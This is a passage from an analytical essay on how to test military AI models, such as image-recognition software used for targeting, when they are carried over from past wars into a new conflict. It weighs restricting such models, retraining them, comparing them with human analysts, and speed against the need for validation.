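Restricting the model to familiar pictures makes its accuracy easier to predict, but it gives half the work back to people. If they got 80% of the unfamiliar pictures right, overall accuracy would be 79%. Somebody also has to decide which pictures are familiar, and hurried staff will be tempted to label a doubtful one "open ground" so that the software can handle it.

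Retraining offers the most in the long run, but engineers need labelled pictures from the new war. Testers then have to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones, because a neural network can lose some of its earlier ability when it learns from new examples. If the retrained model reached 75% accuracy in the new conditions but lost two percentage points in each of the old ones, its overall accuracy would be 75.5%, slightly lower than that of the restricted model with people doing the rest. The retrained model might still be the better choice, because it would free those people for other work.

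A cautious commander could combine the three by restricting the model at first, having people label a random sample of the unfamiliar pictures, and approving it for more conditions as the scores came in. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress about planned regional computing centres that would adapt models to local data, such as data on equipment found in the Indo-Pacific. He did not say how anyone would test the adapted models.

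### Physics and human behaviour

How much testing an inherited model needs also depends on what it predicts. Probasco and colleagues would scrutinise forecasts more closely unless they rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data, like predictions of where a ballistic missile will land. A missile follows the same laws over Taiwan as over Afghanistan, so engineers can test a model of its flight at home and fill gaps with simulation.

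Forecasts of human behaviour can't rely on physical laws. Analysts can observe people's intentions only indirectly, and events such as uprisings number in the hundreds at most, too few for a model to learn much from. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated if they are not based on physics. Many of these models therefore lack a reliable score even from the old war, so testers have no score to reweight for the new one.

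Even perfect data would leave some uncertainty. The researchers compare predicting an enemy's next move to predicting an opponent's in rock, paper, scissors. If the opponent chooses at random, any forecast will be right one time in three on average, however many games the model was trained on.

Most military models, however, mix physics with behaviour. The equations for an Excalibur shell's flight were as accurate in Ukraine as in Iraq, but the hit rate fell sharply because Russian soldiers switched on jammers. The physiology in the model for bleeding patients is sound, but its treatment schedule depends on medics being able to reach the casualty. Testers should therefore examine each input to such a model and ask whether another person, especially an enemy, can change it.

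Analysts can check the physical parts of an inherited model on a test range. To test the behavioural parts, they would need a human opponent who is trying to fool the model, and even then the result might hold only for that opponent. Even if the model has not been validated, a staff can use it to find possibilities they have overlooked. Commanders already use unvalidated campaign models to question their own assumptions, which is sensible as long as nobody treats the output as a forecast.

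### The case against waiting

The Department of War takes the opposing view in its January strategy, telling its staff to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth, in a speech, called barriers such as test and evaluation "operational risks". The argument has force here because nobody can run a fully representative test of a war with China before the war begins. A commander who insisted on such a test would enter the war without tools that might have saved lives.

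An inherited model should be compared with the people who would otherwise do its work, because they learned their jobs in the old wars too. An analyst who spent ten years watching Afghan compounds may never have seen a Chinese missile launcher in use. Charles Pede's six infantry commanders, who checked with headquarters before returning fire, show that people also carry habits from one war to the next. A model with 60% accuracy could be well worth using if people doing the same work would manage only 50%.

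Comparing the model with the analysts also requires testing both in the new conditions. Suppose the analysts in the earlier example are right 92% of the time on open ground and 80% in towns. On the recorded half of the new war, they contribute 42.4 percentage points to overall accuracy and the model contributes 39. To be more accurate overall, the model's accuracy on the unrecorded half would have to be about seven percentage points higher than theirs. Nobody has measured the accuracy of either there.

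The little public evidence on accuracy suggests that people do better than the software. In the figures from early 2024, soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, though the military has since replaced those models. Stanley told Congress that AI can search large data sets faster and "often more accurately" than any analyst alone, but gave no numbers. The stronger evidence for the software comes from the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises and is about staffing and speed.

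Speed can be a good enough reason to use a less accurate model. If an area is too large for people to search, a model that finds 60% of the tanks there finds tanks that would otherwise have been missed. But a blind spot in one of Maven's detectors affects everyone who relies on that detector, and Maven has more than 50,000 users. Analysts trained on the same course also share some habits, but they are more likely to make different mistakes and catch each other's.

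Analysts will usually work with the model, so testers should compare analysts who have it with analysts who don't, using the same pictures from the new conditions. The group with the model could do worse, because people tend to defer to an automated system even against the evidence of their own senses. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), includes "calibrated trust", or trust that matches the system's reliability, among the things to test.

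Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing a model into use is self-defeating. If nobody has mapped how it fails, they say, operators learn not to trust it and bypass it in the field. The first operators in Somalia disconnected Maven, which lends this some support. But the software later improved because engineers had put it in front of those operators, which also supports Drew Cukor's case for fielding early.

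Early fielding and testing can happen together, as they did in the 18th Airborne Corps's 90-day cycles. The strategy calls for operators' feedback "within days not years". Besides complaints, that feedback could include labels for a random sample of cases, which would help reveal errors that operators did not notice.

How dangerous it is to wait for test results also depends on when a military does the testing. Once an invasion has begun, a commander may reasonably use a model that has passed hardly any tests, because the alternative is to search by eye while ships approach the coast. In peacetime, the same staff can label pictures from exercises and patrols without leaving anyone undefended. In the invented example, labelling 100 pictures reduces the uncertainty from fifty points to about ten, and a small team could do that in a day.
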